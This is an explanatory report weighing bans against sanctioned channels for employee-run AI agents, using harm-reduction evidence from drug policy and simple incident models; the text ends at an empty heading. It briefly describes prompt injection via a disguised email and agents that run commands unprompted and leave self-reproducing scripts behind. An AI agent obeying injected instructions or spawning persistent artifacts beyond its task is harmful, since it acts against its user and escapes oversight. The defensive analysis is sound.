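# Banning employee-run AI agents or providing a sanctioned channel: the evidence on harm reduction and prohibition in organizations

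## What employee-run agents are and what an employer can do about them

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running commands or sending email, and tools carry them out. Some employees now run agents for their work without their employer's approval. These agents act with the employee's access, so they can open the same files, accounts and code as the employee. Some employers ban them. Others offer an approved agent, limit what it can reach and record what it does, on the theory that people who want agents will use them anyway. People in public health have argued for decades over a similar choice, whether to forbid a risky behaviour or run services that make it less dangerous. Companies have also had this argument about unapproved software and employees' own phones.

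Which policy works better is mostly a factual question. It depends on how many employees keep using agents under each policy, what goes wrong when they do, and how much of this the employer finds out about.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find agents on company laptops, defines an agent as a program that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. The loop is what separates an agent from a chatbot. In one turn of the loop, the program typically sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, such as searching the mailbox for messages from the past week. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text it sends the model next, and the model uses them to pick another action. The loop ends when the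 model outputs a final answer. A script of a few dozen lines can meet this definition, which doesn't require a commercial product.

### One analyst, one laptop

Suppose an analyst spends three hours every Monday assembling a sales report from a dozen emails and a spreadsheet on a shared drive. Without IT's knowledge, the analyst installs OpenClaw on a work laptop and connects it to the work email account and the drive. OpenClaw is an agent platform that appeared in late 2025 and that some companies have since banned.

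The connection gives the agent access to much more than the report needs. ShiftMag's *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me*, in which a writer links OpenClaw to a Google account, lists the three email permissions the connector requests: read, send and modify. Each covers every message in the account, and Google offers no narrower version for one folder or one sender. An agent that needs twelve emails can therefore read the analyst's salary letters and every contract that clients have attached. It may also be able to open any folder on the shared drive that the analyst can, including ones the analyst has forgotten about.

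The agent can also change things. OpenClaw's security page lists running commands on the host machine, writing files, scheduling tasks, and sending messages through Slack, WhatsApp and other channels. The same page warns that agents can send messages as their user. If an analyst's agent emails a client a wrong figure, the client gets it from the analyst's address.

An employer can't assume that the analyst will have a chance to stop a command, because that depends on the settings, and OpenClaw's own pages give different defaults. The security page describes a setup that blocks any command missing from an approved list until the user agrees to it. OpenClaw's documentation describes a setup for a single trusted user, in which commands run on the machine without an approval prompt unless the user tightens the setting.

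When the analyst pastes text into a chatbot instead, they choose each passage to disclose, read the answer, and carry out any next steps by hand. A careless paste can still leak a trade secret, but the leak is limited to the pasted text. The agent has standing access to material the analyst has never looked at, and it can act while the analyst is away. Agents run by staff with wider access can do more damage. *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026) mentions agents that query databases and modify production records. The employee's own permissions still limit the agent, so if the analyst can only read the spreadsheet, the agent can't overwrite it.

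Canale and Soulis point out that an agent can also install packages, write scripts and schedule jobs without anyone's approval, and that some of these call a model in turn. Uninstalling the agent may not remove them.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email, a shared document or a web page, and the model treats them as commands from its user. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* describes it as the most documented OpenClaw risk and one that the developers cannot fully eliminate. The attack often fails. ShiftMag's writer tried it by sending an email disguised as a delivery confirmation from a throwaway account, and the model detected it. But this was a single attempt by an amateur, and anyone can email the analyst.

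### Which agents are on work machines, and how many

Canale and Soulis sort the agents and agent parts on company laptops into nine classes. The most familiar are coding tools: command-line agents such as Claude Code, code editors built around a model such as Cursor, and extensions for ordinary editors such as GitHub Copilot. Desktop agents such as Claude Desktop do similar work for people who don't program, and agentic browsers such as Perplexity's Comet operate websites for the user. Other classes cover the parts used to build or run agents, including programs that run a model on the laptop itself, frameworks for writing agents, and supporting infrastructure such as MCP servers. These servers are small programs that give an agent access to a tool or data source through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The last class is home-made agents, which are scripts that call a model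 in a loop and run commands.

This range matters for any ban because an IT department can put a signed product with an installer on a blocklist, but an agent can also be as simple as a text file with no product name, run by the same general-purpose interpreter that developers use all day.

Some agents don't run on the employee's laptop. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse works in a virtual machine that Meta provides for each user. If an analyst connected Muse to a work mailbox, a scan of the laptop would find no program, so the employer would have to look for the connection in the mail system.

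Personal agents became a mass product in the autumn of 2026. Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, six weeks after launch, and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Muse can browse the web, send email and book travel. OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, took longer to reach ordinary subscribers. A Dot on a personal account required a plan starting at $100 before OpenAI opened them to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots keep working after the user closes the app, and they will soon have their own email addresses. An employee could then bring one into a work thread by copying it in.

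None of these figures measures use at work, and the most common use of Muse is shopping. The evidence that people use personal agents for work is indirect. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that 58% of employed people who pay for their own AI subscription use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, which suggests that many privately bought agents will handle an employer's documents. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 38% of employed American adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Agent use was much lower but growing. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a consultancy's survey of almost 9,000 regular AI users, found that the integration of agents into workflows had more than doubled since 2025, but this is weak evidence about everyone else.

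Adoption was further along among developers. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments. Some of those servers were missing from the central inventory, but both percentages include approved and unapproved installations.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of agents in interviews with 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations. Participants at 26 of the 27 described unapproved AI use as common, but they were describing people typing into public chatbots. This is weak evidence about December 2026, because the interviews ran from December 2025 to April 2026, ending months before Muse existed, and managers can only report what they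 know about. Most of what researchers have learned about unapproved AI at work also concerns chatbots.

### Five policies

Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that people use for work without the IT department's approval, and shadow AI is shadow IT that uses AI. An unsanctioned agent is one that someone uses for work without the employer's approval, so the analyst's OpenClaw counts even if the firm has no rule about agents. BYOD, short for "bring your own device", means using a personal phone or computer for work. It can be shadow IT or official policy, and it matters for agents because an employer has much less control over an employee's own laptop than over a company one.

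The terms "harm reduction" and "prohibition" come from public health. Harm reduction aims to lower the damage done by a behaviour without requiring people to stop. The usual example is a needle exchange, which gives clean needles to people who inject drugs. Prohibition forbids the behaviour. The comparison with agents is loose in at least one respect, because an employer may well want more of the work that agents do, whereas a needle exchange is not meant to increase drug injection.

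An employer facing the analyst's OpenClaw has five policies to choose from:

1. No rule. The employer has said nothing about agents, and the analyst breaks no policy by running one.
2. A paper ban. A written policy forbids agents, but no technical control stops anyone from installing one. It works on people who have read the policy and are willing to follow it.
3. An enforced ban. Technical controls back the prohibition, for example by letting only listed programs run on company machines. Of the 27 Australian organizations, the only one that reported no shadow AI credited early and comprehensive blocking of tools it had not approved.
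4. A sanctioned channel. The employer offers an approved way to use agents, with limits on access and a record of what they do. OpenClaw's documentation sketches a simple version for a company team: a dedicated machine or virtual machine, with its own user account and browser profile, and no sign-in to anyone's personal accounts.
5. A sanctioned channel with a ban on everything outside it. The analyst may use the company's agent and no other. The ban can be a paper ban or an enforced one.

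An employer can ban employee-run agents and also provide an approved one, an option that the usual phrase "ban or allow" leaves out. Under this combination, the analyst is forbidden to run their own OpenClaw, just as under a ban alone, but has an approved agent to use. A manager who hears "allow" may think the proposal is to let employees run any agent they like, when it is to approve one and block the rest. Treating the two measures as alternatives also makes evidence easier to misread. If a company introduces an approved agent and blocks the others in the same month, either measure could explain a later fall in unsanctioned use. A comparison of an enforced ban with no rule can't show whether the ban would work better or worse alongside an approved agent.

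The combination is also hard to enforce, because the approved agent and the forbidden one may be the same product. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies, and are also available to individual subscribers. The difference between a sanctioned Dot and an unsanctioned one is then the account it runs under, so a filter that uses a list of product names can't separate them.

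How much enforcement matters depends on who runs the agents. Canale and Soulis expect most of them to be well-intentioned employees who install an agent to get more done, often don't know that a policy exists, and don't try to hide what they're doing. A clear notice might be enough for these employees, and Canale and Soulis's detector shows a notice that the user must acknowledge but doesn't block anything. They argue that blocking agents without visibility into their use pushes that use into channels that are harder to see, which is plausible, but they don't measure it. Employees who deliberately hide an agent, for example inside a virtual machine, are harder to stop, and Canale and Soulis concede that a determined user with administrator rights can get around software on the laptop.

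### What counts as doing better

The policies can be compared on three outcomes. Adoption is the share of employees who use agents for work, measured separately for sanctioned and unsanctioned use because a policy can raise total use while lowering unsanctioned use. Incidents are events in which an agent's actions do damage, such as leaking data, deleting files or sending a message it should not have sent. They vary greatly in severity, so a count alone can mislead. Visibility is the share of agent use that the organization can see and attribute to a person and a machine.

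An employer can't shut down or repair an agent it doesn't know about, so visibility is valuable in itself. OpenClaw, for example, saves session transcripts on the laptop's disk. After a leak, those files could show what the agent did, but only to an investigator who knew it was there. The vendor behind the developer figures also reports that security teams see roughly a third of the AI in use at their organizations. It studied customers of its own discovery product, so it has an interest in a low number.

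Better visibility can also make logged incidents rise while real incidents fall. Suppose a firm with a paper ban has ten incidents a year and detects a fifth of them, so it logs two. It then replaces the ban with a sanctioned channel. Real incidents fall to five, but the firm now detects four-fifths of them, so it logs four. Limited visibility also makes it hard to interpret the case of the Australian organization that reported no shadow AI. Its blocking may have worked, or its staff may have moved to their own phones, and researchers can't tell which from an interview with a manager.

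The three outcomes don't include the work lost to a ban. Estimates of that loss vary widely, even for programmers, the group researchers have studied most. Canale and Soulis cite a controlled experiment in which AI assistance sped up a well-defined task by 55.8%, and a randomized trial in which it made experienced developers 19% slower on mature code. Both studies tested tools much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the effect on speed is probably more favourable now, though how much more is unclear.

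An employer can weigh the time the analyst's agent saves against the expected loss from a leak, though the real figures are hard to estimate. Three hours a week comes to about 140 hours a year. Suppose the unsanctioned agent saves all of that time, and a serious leak would do damage equivalent to 20,000 hours of work. If the agent adds a 1% yearly chance of such a leak, the expected loss is 200 hours, and a ban that the analyst obeys is worthwhile. At 0.5%, the expected loss is 100 hours, which is less than the time saved, so the ban does more harm than good. A sanctioned channel could keep most of the 140 hours and also lower the chance of a leak, by an amount that depends on how tight its limits are and whether the analyst switches to it.

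## Models of when a ban raises or lowers harm

Employees won't all respond to the same policy in the same way. Under a ban, some will give up their agents and others will keep using them in secret. An approved agent will attract people who had never tried one. Simple models can add up these responses. Most of their inputs are guesses, so they can't show which policy is best for a given company, but they do show which inputs would change the answer.

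### How people respond to a ban or an approved agent

An employer that bans agents hopes to deter employees who would otherwise use them. A ban that exists only as a written policy relies on employees respecting the rule or fearing getting caught, while an enforced ban also stops those who are willing to break it.

Displacement is a move from a forbidden product or place to another. "Employees won't just stop using GenAI; they'll start looking for workarounds," the MIT researcher Nick van der Meulen says in PYMNTS's *How to Manage Risks When Employees Use AI Secretly for Work*. He predicts that they will turn to personal devices and unsanctioned accounts. The summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bring Your Own AI* says that banning these tools won't work. Both are predictions about chatbots, but agents offer further workarounds. According to Canale and Soulis, most agents let the user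 switch model providers by editing one setting, so an employee whose company blocks one provider can go through a reseller. An agent that runs a model on the laptop needs no connection to a provider.

Displacement can raise or lower harm. If the analyst forwards twelve emails and a spreadsheet to a personal account and runs OpenClaw at home, the company loses control of those files. But the agent can no longer open the rest of the work mailbox or write to clients from the analyst's work address. If the analyst instead connects a cloud agent such as Muse to the work mailbox, the agent has the same access to email as before and is harder for IT to find.

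A ban can also make agent use harder for the employer to see, because people who keep using agents have a reason to hide it. *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* reports three studies of a related effect, with 1,678 people applying for small paid jobs and 477 evaluating the applicants. When applicants had to disclose any use of AI, visible use fell, but some applicants used it covertly. The studies tested a disclosure rule, not a ban, and the applicants had no long-term employer to worry about.

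Hiding the use of an agent probably makes each user riskier too. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of how office workers learn to use generative AI, argues that concealment stops them from sharing knowledge and settling on norms of use. An analyst who can't mention OpenClaw at work won't hear from a colleague that its default settings are dangerous, and may hesitate to report a mistake.

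Allowing employees to use AI doesn't by itself let an employer see how they use it, even when they have nothing to hide. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court considered a company that let staff use ChatGPT through personal accounts, where the company couldn't see what they were doing. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) reports that the court ruled the arrangement was not employee monitoring as long as the employer didn't know who was using ChatGPT, when or how much.

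Approving agents can also cause harm through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safeguard makes an activity seem safer. An analyst who knows that IT has vetted an agent may give it more confidential files and check its work less. Approval also shifts some of the blame for an accident to the company.

Researchers have studied risk compensation most closely in driving. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 2001 report on tobacco, describes economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that careless driving more than cancelled the benefit of safer cars. Many later studies contradicted this, finding that drivers do speed more but that deaths and injuries fall overall. One study found that air bags cut road deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%, although more pedestrians and cyclists died. The chapter also quotes traffic researcher Leonard Evans, who saw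 no evidence that drivers changed their behaviour when a safety measure was largely invisible to them. If employees respond similarly, quietly narrowing an agent's permissions should cause less extra risk-taking than announcing that the agent is safe.

### A formula for expected incidents

The same chapter gives a formula from the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, in which total harm is the harm per use, times the number of uses per user, times the number of users. For agents, it is convenient to combine the first two terms into a yearly incident rate per user. This rate differs between people who use the approved agent, people who use an unsanctioned one openly, and people who hide it, so the formula needs a term for each group:

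Expected incidents per year = (sanctioned users × their rate) + (open users × their rate) + (hidden users × their rate)

The numbers below are made up for illustration. Suppose a company has no rule and 400 employees openly use their own agents, each with a 2% chance of causing an incident in a year. Hidden use is 1.5 times as risky, which means a 3% chance. Everyone who keeps using an agent under a ban hides it.

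| Policy | Sanctioned users | Open users | Hidden users | Expected incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 400 at 2% | 0 | 8.0 |
| Paper ban that deters 20% | 0 | 0 | 320 at 3% | 9.6 |
| Enforced ban that deters 80% | 0 | 0 | 80 at 3% | 2.4 |
| Sanctioned channel | 595 at 0.5% | 105 at 2% | 0 | 5.1 |
| Sanctioned channel and enforced ban | 679 at 0.5% | 0 | 21 at 3% | 4.0 |

The paper ban removes 80 users but makes the other 320 riskier, so the company has more incidents than it would with no rule. The enforced ban leaves so few users that the extra risk from hiding hardly matters. In general, a ban beats having no rule when the share of users who remain, multiplied by 1.5, is less than one, which means the ban must deter more than a third of users.

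The sanctioned channel attracts 300 new users, bringing the total to 700. Most of them use the approved agent, which carries a quarter of the original risk, but 105 keep their own agents. A ban has to deter about 58% of the original users to produce fewer incidents than the channel does. In the last row, the company keeps the channel and blocks all other agents. Four-fifths of the 105 then move to the approved agent, and the other 21 keep using their own in secret.

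The usual objection to harm reduction is that it increases use. Cawley and Dragone (2022) model this effect for addictive goods in *Introduction of a Harm Reduction Method*. Advocates expect a safer product such as an e-cigarette to draw smokers away from cigarettes, while opponents expect it to attract people who would never have smoked. Agents aren't addictive in the way cigarettes are, and an employer may welcome the 300 newcomers, but each of them still adds some risk.

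The enforced ban alone results in the fewest incidents. Adding a channel raises the total from 2.4 to 4.0, because 679 people at low risk cause more incidents in total than a handful at high risk. But the channel also allows 620 more people to use agents. If every user saves 140 hours a year, as the analyst does, those additional users save about 87,000 hours. The ban alone avoids 1.6 incidents, so it is preferable only if an average incident does more harm than losing about 53,000 hours of work. If a typical user saves a tenth as much time as the analyst, that threshold drops to about 5,300 hours, and a company with sensitive data might reasonably choose the ban.

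### Which assumptions matter most

An employer can rank these policies by number of incidents without knowing the true incident rate, which is probably the hardest input to measure. If every rate in the example doubled, every total would double too, and the order would stay the same. The ranking depends on how much riskier one kind of use is than another and on how many people move between them. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

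| Assumption | Range tried | Policy | Expected incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users a ban deters | 20% to 80% | Ban | 9.6 to 2.4 |
| Risk of hidden use, compared with open use | 1 to 3 times | Ban that deters 80% | 1.6 to 4.8 |
| Yearly incident rate inside the channel | 0.25% to 1% | Channel | 3.6 to 8.1 |
| Share of users who stay outside the channel | 5% to 40% | Channel | 4.0 to 7.7 |
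| Total users once there is a channel | 400 to 1,000 | Channel | 2.9 to 7.3 |

The result depends most on how many users the ban deters. If hidden use is three times as risky as open use, a ban has to deter two-thirds of users just to match having no rule, but one that deters 80% still leads to fewer incidents than the sanctioned channel. If hiding adds no risk, any deterrence is an improvement. Displacement into hidden use is therefore a weak argument against a ban that stops most users, and a much stronger one against a ban that deters few.

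The example probably overstates the harm of paper bans, because it assumes that everyone who ignores one hides their use. Employees who have never heard of the policy have no reason to hide. More than half of the 320 people who keep using agents under the paper ban would have to hide their use before the expected total rose above 8. Below that threshold, even this weak ban reduces expected harm somewhat.

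*Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, a paper on the ethics of new technologies, notes that harm reduction has traditionally targeted practices that persist whether or not they are legal and become more harmful when criminalized. In the formula, those two conditions are low deterrence and a high risk from hidden use. A ban backfires only when both hold. Heroin injection arguably meets them, but whether employee-run agents do will vary by company.

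The channel's benefit depends on how much safer the approved agent is than the analyst's own. At an incident rate of 0.5% a year, it is four times as safe. If it were only twice as safe, the channel would produce 8.05 incidents, slightly more than having no rule, because the extra users would cancel the gain. Risk compensation could have this effect without any fault in the agent. If people gave the approved agent twice as many tasks and each task carried the same risk, their yearly rate would rise from 0.5% to 1%.

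This is why the failure of bans that exist only on paper is weak evidence for sanctioned channels. MacCoun and Martin (2008) criticize the same inference in debates about drugs, where people often assume that if prohibition has many problems, legalization must work better. A sanctioned agent with access to everyone's mailbox and no approval prompts could be as dangerous as the analyst's OpenClaw, and many more people would use it.

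Adding a paper ban to a channel can also backfire. Suppose the ban persuades a fifth of the 105 people outside the channel to switch to the approved agent, and the other 84 start hiding their use. Expected incidents rise from 5.1 to 5.6. The ban has to get 40% of the 105 to switch before it lowers expected incidents. That might be easier than deterring 40% of users with a ban alone, since people who switch keep the time they save.

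### Why people stay outside an approved channel

In the example, 15% of users ignore the approved agent. Some of them may find it worse than their own. The share is unlikely to be zero in practice, because people interviewed in Australia by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reported that unapproved AI use persisted after employers introduced official tools.

*Managing Generative AI in Firms*, a 2024 working paper by Waters-Lynch, Allen, Potts and Berg, proposes a theory of hidden use called shadow user innovation. It draws on user innovation, an established idea in economics that people who use a product often find uses its maker never thought of. Generative AI lends itself to this because it is a general tool and the person doing a job knows best which parts a machine could take over. An analyst, unlike the IT department, knows that the Monday report takes three hours and follows the same steps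 every week. Workers hide their innovations when they have more to lose than to gain by telling anyone.

Employees hide their AI use for several reasons that have little to do with security. Hvylya's *Employees Hide AI Use From Managers* reports an argument by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School that some workers fear punishment for using an unapproved tool, some doubt that the company would share the gains with them, and others don't want to reveal that they now do far less work. Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025) adds the wish to keep an advantage over coworkers and the fear of looking replaceable. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, cites a Slack survey in which the most common reasons included feeling that using AI is cheating and fearing looking lazy.

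If the analyst tells a manager about OpenClaw, the company may learn how to save three hours a week for everyone who prepares a similar report. For 50 people, that is 150 hours a week. The analyst may be thanked, or may be given three more hours of other work. Under a ban, the analyst would also have to admit to breaking a rule, which makes staying silent more attractive. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) cites Waters-Lynch and colleagues, among others, for the claim that prohibition without a usable alternative tends to make employees hide experiments that had been visible.

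A sanctioned channel removes the fear of punishment but leaves most of the other motives in place. It may strengthen one of them, because its records show the employer in detail how each person does their job. *Labor as Capital*, by Cullen, Li and Li, models workers whose employer can record their work and use the recordings to build AI. The workers withhold knowledge to protect themselves, since a company that has recorded what they know needs them less.

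Cullen and colleagues compare two remedies. If each worker owns the data about their own work and can sell it, workers stop withholding what they know, but every sale weakens the bargaining position of colleagues with similar knowledge, and all the workers may end up worse off. If workers own the data collectively, they share what they know and keep part of the gains. An employer who wants people to use a logged agent therefore has to consider how else the logs could be used. In the example, if mistrust of the logs doubled the number of people outside the channel from 105 to 210, expected incidents would rise from 5.1 to 6.7. A promise to use the logs only for security might help if employees believed it.

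### The claim that prohibition leaves risk near baseline

Bello and Hastings also propose a model that rates companies on five levels of maturity in dealing with employees' personal AI accounts, with prohibition as the lowest. The abstract says that prohibition leaves risk close to where it was without controls. Canale and Soulis cite this result to support their claim that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem.

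The model's main input is how many of seven families of technical controls a company has switched on:

- tools that map where sensitive data sits and where it goes
- brokers that watch and control traffic between employees and cloud services
- tools that inspect content as it leaves the company and can block it
- checks on the settings of online applications
- management of identities and of who can open what
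- management of permissions in cloud systems
- web gateways that restrict particular sites

Bello and Hastings then calculate a gap: the share of the protection described in AI governance frameworks that a company can't enforce when employees use personal accounts. They assume that only a quarter of what the frameworks cover is enforceable without technical controls, which puts the starting gap at about 0.77. Each family of controls closes some of it:

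Gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven families in use)

| Level | Families in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

Prohibition scores badly because Bello and Hastings define it as a policy with no active technical controls. That puts a zero in the formula, so the gap stays at 0.77, and the paper defines the baseline as the gap at level 1. The result therefore follows from the definitions, regardless of how employees behave. Bello and Hastings varied the assumed 25% between 15% and 40%, and the higher levels always came out ahead, which they acknowledge was inevitable because the structure of the equations fixes the direction.

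Bello and Hastings use "prohibition" to mean a written ban without enforcement, and their model has no level for an enforced ban. A company enforcing a ban might well start with a web gateway that blocks AI sites, but gateways appear only at level 3, alongside an approved tool and training. The calculation ignores the tool and the training because it assigns numbers only to technical controls. A company that banned all AI and switched on all seven families of technical controls, but offered no approved tool or training, would therefore get a gap of 0.08, the same as the best level. Controls produce a better result than no controls in this model, but the model can't help an employer choose between an enforced ban and a sanctioned channel.

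Bello and Hastings acknowledge most of this. They call the model "deterministic and parameterized, not empirical" and leave testing to later work. They also argue separately that a ban doesn't remove the reasons people use AI. That argument doesn't depend on the model, and it is a sensible one against relying on a ban that exists only on paper.

### A model of tools that make more tools

The incident formula describes a single year and treats each user's risk as fixed. Canale and Soulis model the buildup over time of artifacts, their term for the unapproved scripts, scheduled tasks and MCP servers that agents leave behind.

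They start with ordinary shadow IT, in which people acquire tools and the tools don't reproduce:

S(t+1) = (1 − δ) × S(t) + κ × A(t)

S is the stock of unapproved tools in month t, and A is the number of employees who use them. Each of these employees acquires κ new tools a month. A share δ of the stock disappears each month because IT finds and removes tools or employees stop using them. If 100 employees each acquire one tool every 20 months and 5% of the stock disappears each month, the stock levels off at 100 tools, with five added and five lost each month.

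For agents, the equation gains a term:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

X is the stock of unapproved artifacts, and A is now the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of them creates ρ artifacts a month with the agent's help. Canale and Soulis expect ρ to be far larger than κ. A share φ of the stock is agentic, meaning it can create further artifacts without a person. Each of these creates σ new artifacts a month, so the stock reproduces at a monthly rate of σφ.

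If σφ is smaller than δ, the company loses artifacts faster than they reproduce, and the stock levels off at ρA/(δ − σφ) once the number of users is steady. If σφ is larger than δ, the stock grows exponentially.

In this example, a company has 100 agent users who each create one artifact every two months (ρ = 0.5). A fifth of the artifacts are agentic, and each of those creates a new artifact every two months (σφ = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). The stock of artifacts starts at zero. The columns below differ only in how quickly artifacts disappear.

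| Months | Stock if 15% disappear each month | Stock if 5% disappear each month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 460 | 796 |
| 36 | 842 | 4,792 |
| 60 | 954 | 17,679 |

If 15% disappears, the stock approaches a limit of 1,000. If 5% disappears, it grows without limit and eventually doubles about every 14 months. After one year, the two companies would not look very different.

Deterring users has a limited effect here because the number of users doesn't appear in the growth rate. Suppose a ban deters 80 of the 100 users and the other 20 hide their use. IT then finds less of what they leave behind, and the monthly loss falls from 15% to 5%. At first the company is much better off. But the stock is now above the threshold, and after 34 months the 20 hidden users have left more artifacts than the 100 open ones would have. A ban that also stopped unapproved scripts from running could avoid this by lowering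 σ or raising δ. Canale and Soulis list such controls as remedies, along with approved alternatives, which reduce the number of people using unapproved agents.

How seriously to take this depends mainly on σ, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of it. They cite data showing that tools which change something in the world grew from 27% to 65% of MCP usage in little more than a year, but concede this shows that agents are acting more, not that artifacts are reproducing. They don't claim that any company is above the threshold today. The equation is also linear, so growth above the threshold never stops, whereas a real company would run out of computing budget or useful tasks to automate.

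People probably also abandon most home-made scripts within a few months. This counts towards δ even if IT never finds any of the scripts, and could keep a company below the threshold without any effort. If artifacts don't reproduce at all, the 20 hidden users in the example level off at 200 artifacts and the 100 open users at about 333, so the ban still leaves fewer artifacts. Many of those artifacts would be harmless, since the count includes forgotten scripts that rename files as well as ones that can send email.

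## Public-health studies of harm-reduction services

Modern harm reduction was partly a response to HIV. Shared needles spread the virus, and needle exchanges opened across Europe in the 1980s and eventually in the United States (Brookings, 2024). Supervised consumption sites, where staff watch for overdoses while people take drugs they bring, date from about the same time. *Four decades of overdose prevention centres* (Keemink, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the same epidemic. Researchers have also studied opioid agonist treatment, in which patients take a prescribed opioid such as methadone in place of heroin, and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

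A harm-reduction service can make each use less harmful, change how much people use, or bring staff into contact with people who had been hiding their use. These effects enter the incident formula in different places, though debates often merge them. Less harm per use lowers each user's yearly incident rate, more use raises it, and contact moves people out of the hidden group. The evidence is by far the strongest for less harm per use. Studies disagree about how services affect the amount of use, and most studies of contact are weak.

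Nearly all these services operate where the drugs are illegal, so the studies compare a ban plus a service with a ban alone. They provide evidence on whether an employer that forbids employee-run agents should also offer an approved one, but much less on whether it should lift the ban.

### Needle programmes and opioid agonist treatment

Aspinall and colleagues pooled the studies of needle programmes and HIV in *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission* (2014). In *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission*, Platt, Minozzi and colleagues (2017) did the same for hepatitis C, which also spreads through shared equipment. Their paper is a Cochrane review, a type of medical review with strict rules for finding and grading studies.

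In the table, 1 means that people who used a service caught the virus as often as people who didn't, and 0.4 means a 60% lower risk. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. The HIV figures come from *Needle and syringe programmes (NSP) to reduce HIV transmission*, a summary by the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA).

| Service | Virus | Relative risk | 95% interval |
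|---|---|---|---|
| Needle programmes, all studies | HIV | 0.66 | 0.43 to 1.01 |
| Needle programmes, six better studies | HIV | 0.42 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| Needle programmes, Europe | Hepatitis C | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.62 |
| Needle programmes, North America | Hepatitis C | 1.25 | 0.63 to 2.46 |
| Opioid agonist treatment | Hepatitis C | 0.51 | 0.40 to 0.63 |
| Treatment and needle programmes together | Hepatitis C | 0.26 | 0.07 to 0.89 |

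Taken together, the HIV studies narrowly fail to rule out no effect, but the better ones suggest a 58% reduction. For hepatitis C, the results are most consistent for agonist treatment. Needle programmes seem to work in Europe, but the confidence interval for North America is so wide that they might help or do nothing there. The journal version of the Cochrane review, *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing HCV transmission*, rates the evidence as low quality for agonist treatment and very low quality for needle programmes alone.

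Those ratings partly reflect a shortage of randomized trials. According to Bristol Health Partners' *Interventions for reducing hepatitis C infection in people who inject drugs*, the Cochrane team considers such trials no longer ethical because they would deny some people clean needles. Researchers instead compare people who chose to use a service with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ from the start. *Trends in HIV incidence following scale-up of harm reduction interventions* mentions an Indian study in which needle-programme users had a higher risk of HIV, perhaps because people who inject often are more likely to attend. An employer comparing staff who sign up for an approved agent with those who don't would have the same problem.

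In Hai Phong, Vietnam, new HIV infections fell after control programmes began, but new hepatitis C infections did not. This is probably because hepatitis C spreads more easily through shared syringes. *HIV control programs reduce HIV incidence but not HCV incidence* reports that a syringe contaminated with hepatitis C is 5 to 20 times as infectious as one contaminated with HIV. People who share needles less often but don't stop may therefore avoid HIV and still catch hepatitis C.

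Few studies measure sharing, frequency of injection and medical care separately. *Impact of scaling up harm reduction interventions on injecting risk behaviours* does so for 4,897 people who injected drugs in Kenya between 2012 and 2015. Those who used needle programmes had 69% lower odds of having shared a syringe the last time they injected. People on agonist treatment injected 79% less often and had 95% lower odds of sharing. These effects are suspiciously large. People who enter treatment may already be trying to inject less, and participants reported their own use of the services. But the Kenyan results do show why agonist treatment has stronger evidence of preventing hepatitis C than clean needles. Treatment replaces some injections instead of only making them safer.

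More recent reviews mostly agree that harm-reduction services reduce blood-borne infections. A 2024 overview, *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, reports positive conclusions in 71.4% of the reviews that covered needle programmes and in all of those on agonist treatment. Only one review found no significant benefit from needle programmes, and three were inconclusive. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because reviews often draw on the same studies and several of these were of poor quality.

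### Naloxone

Naloxone restores breathing within minutes, and a bystander can give it. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* (Fischer, Asher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed programmes that train people to recognize an overdose and send them home with the drug. In 41 studies published up to 2018, participants reported the outcomes of 10,328 uses. Survival after receiving naloxone was 98.3% in programmes serving people who use drugs, 95.0% in those serving families and other community members, and 92.4% in those for police. Results were similar in five later studies from the years when fentanyl, a very potent opioid, had spread.

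Naloxone almost certainly works on an individual overdose, but the 98.3% figure overstates what the programmes achieve, because some of the survivors would have lived without it. The studies also lost track of most participants. Where programmes recorded outcomes only when someone came back, for example for a refill, the median study had follow-up data on 10.5% of participants. A person whose friend died may be less likely to return.

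### Supervised consumption sites

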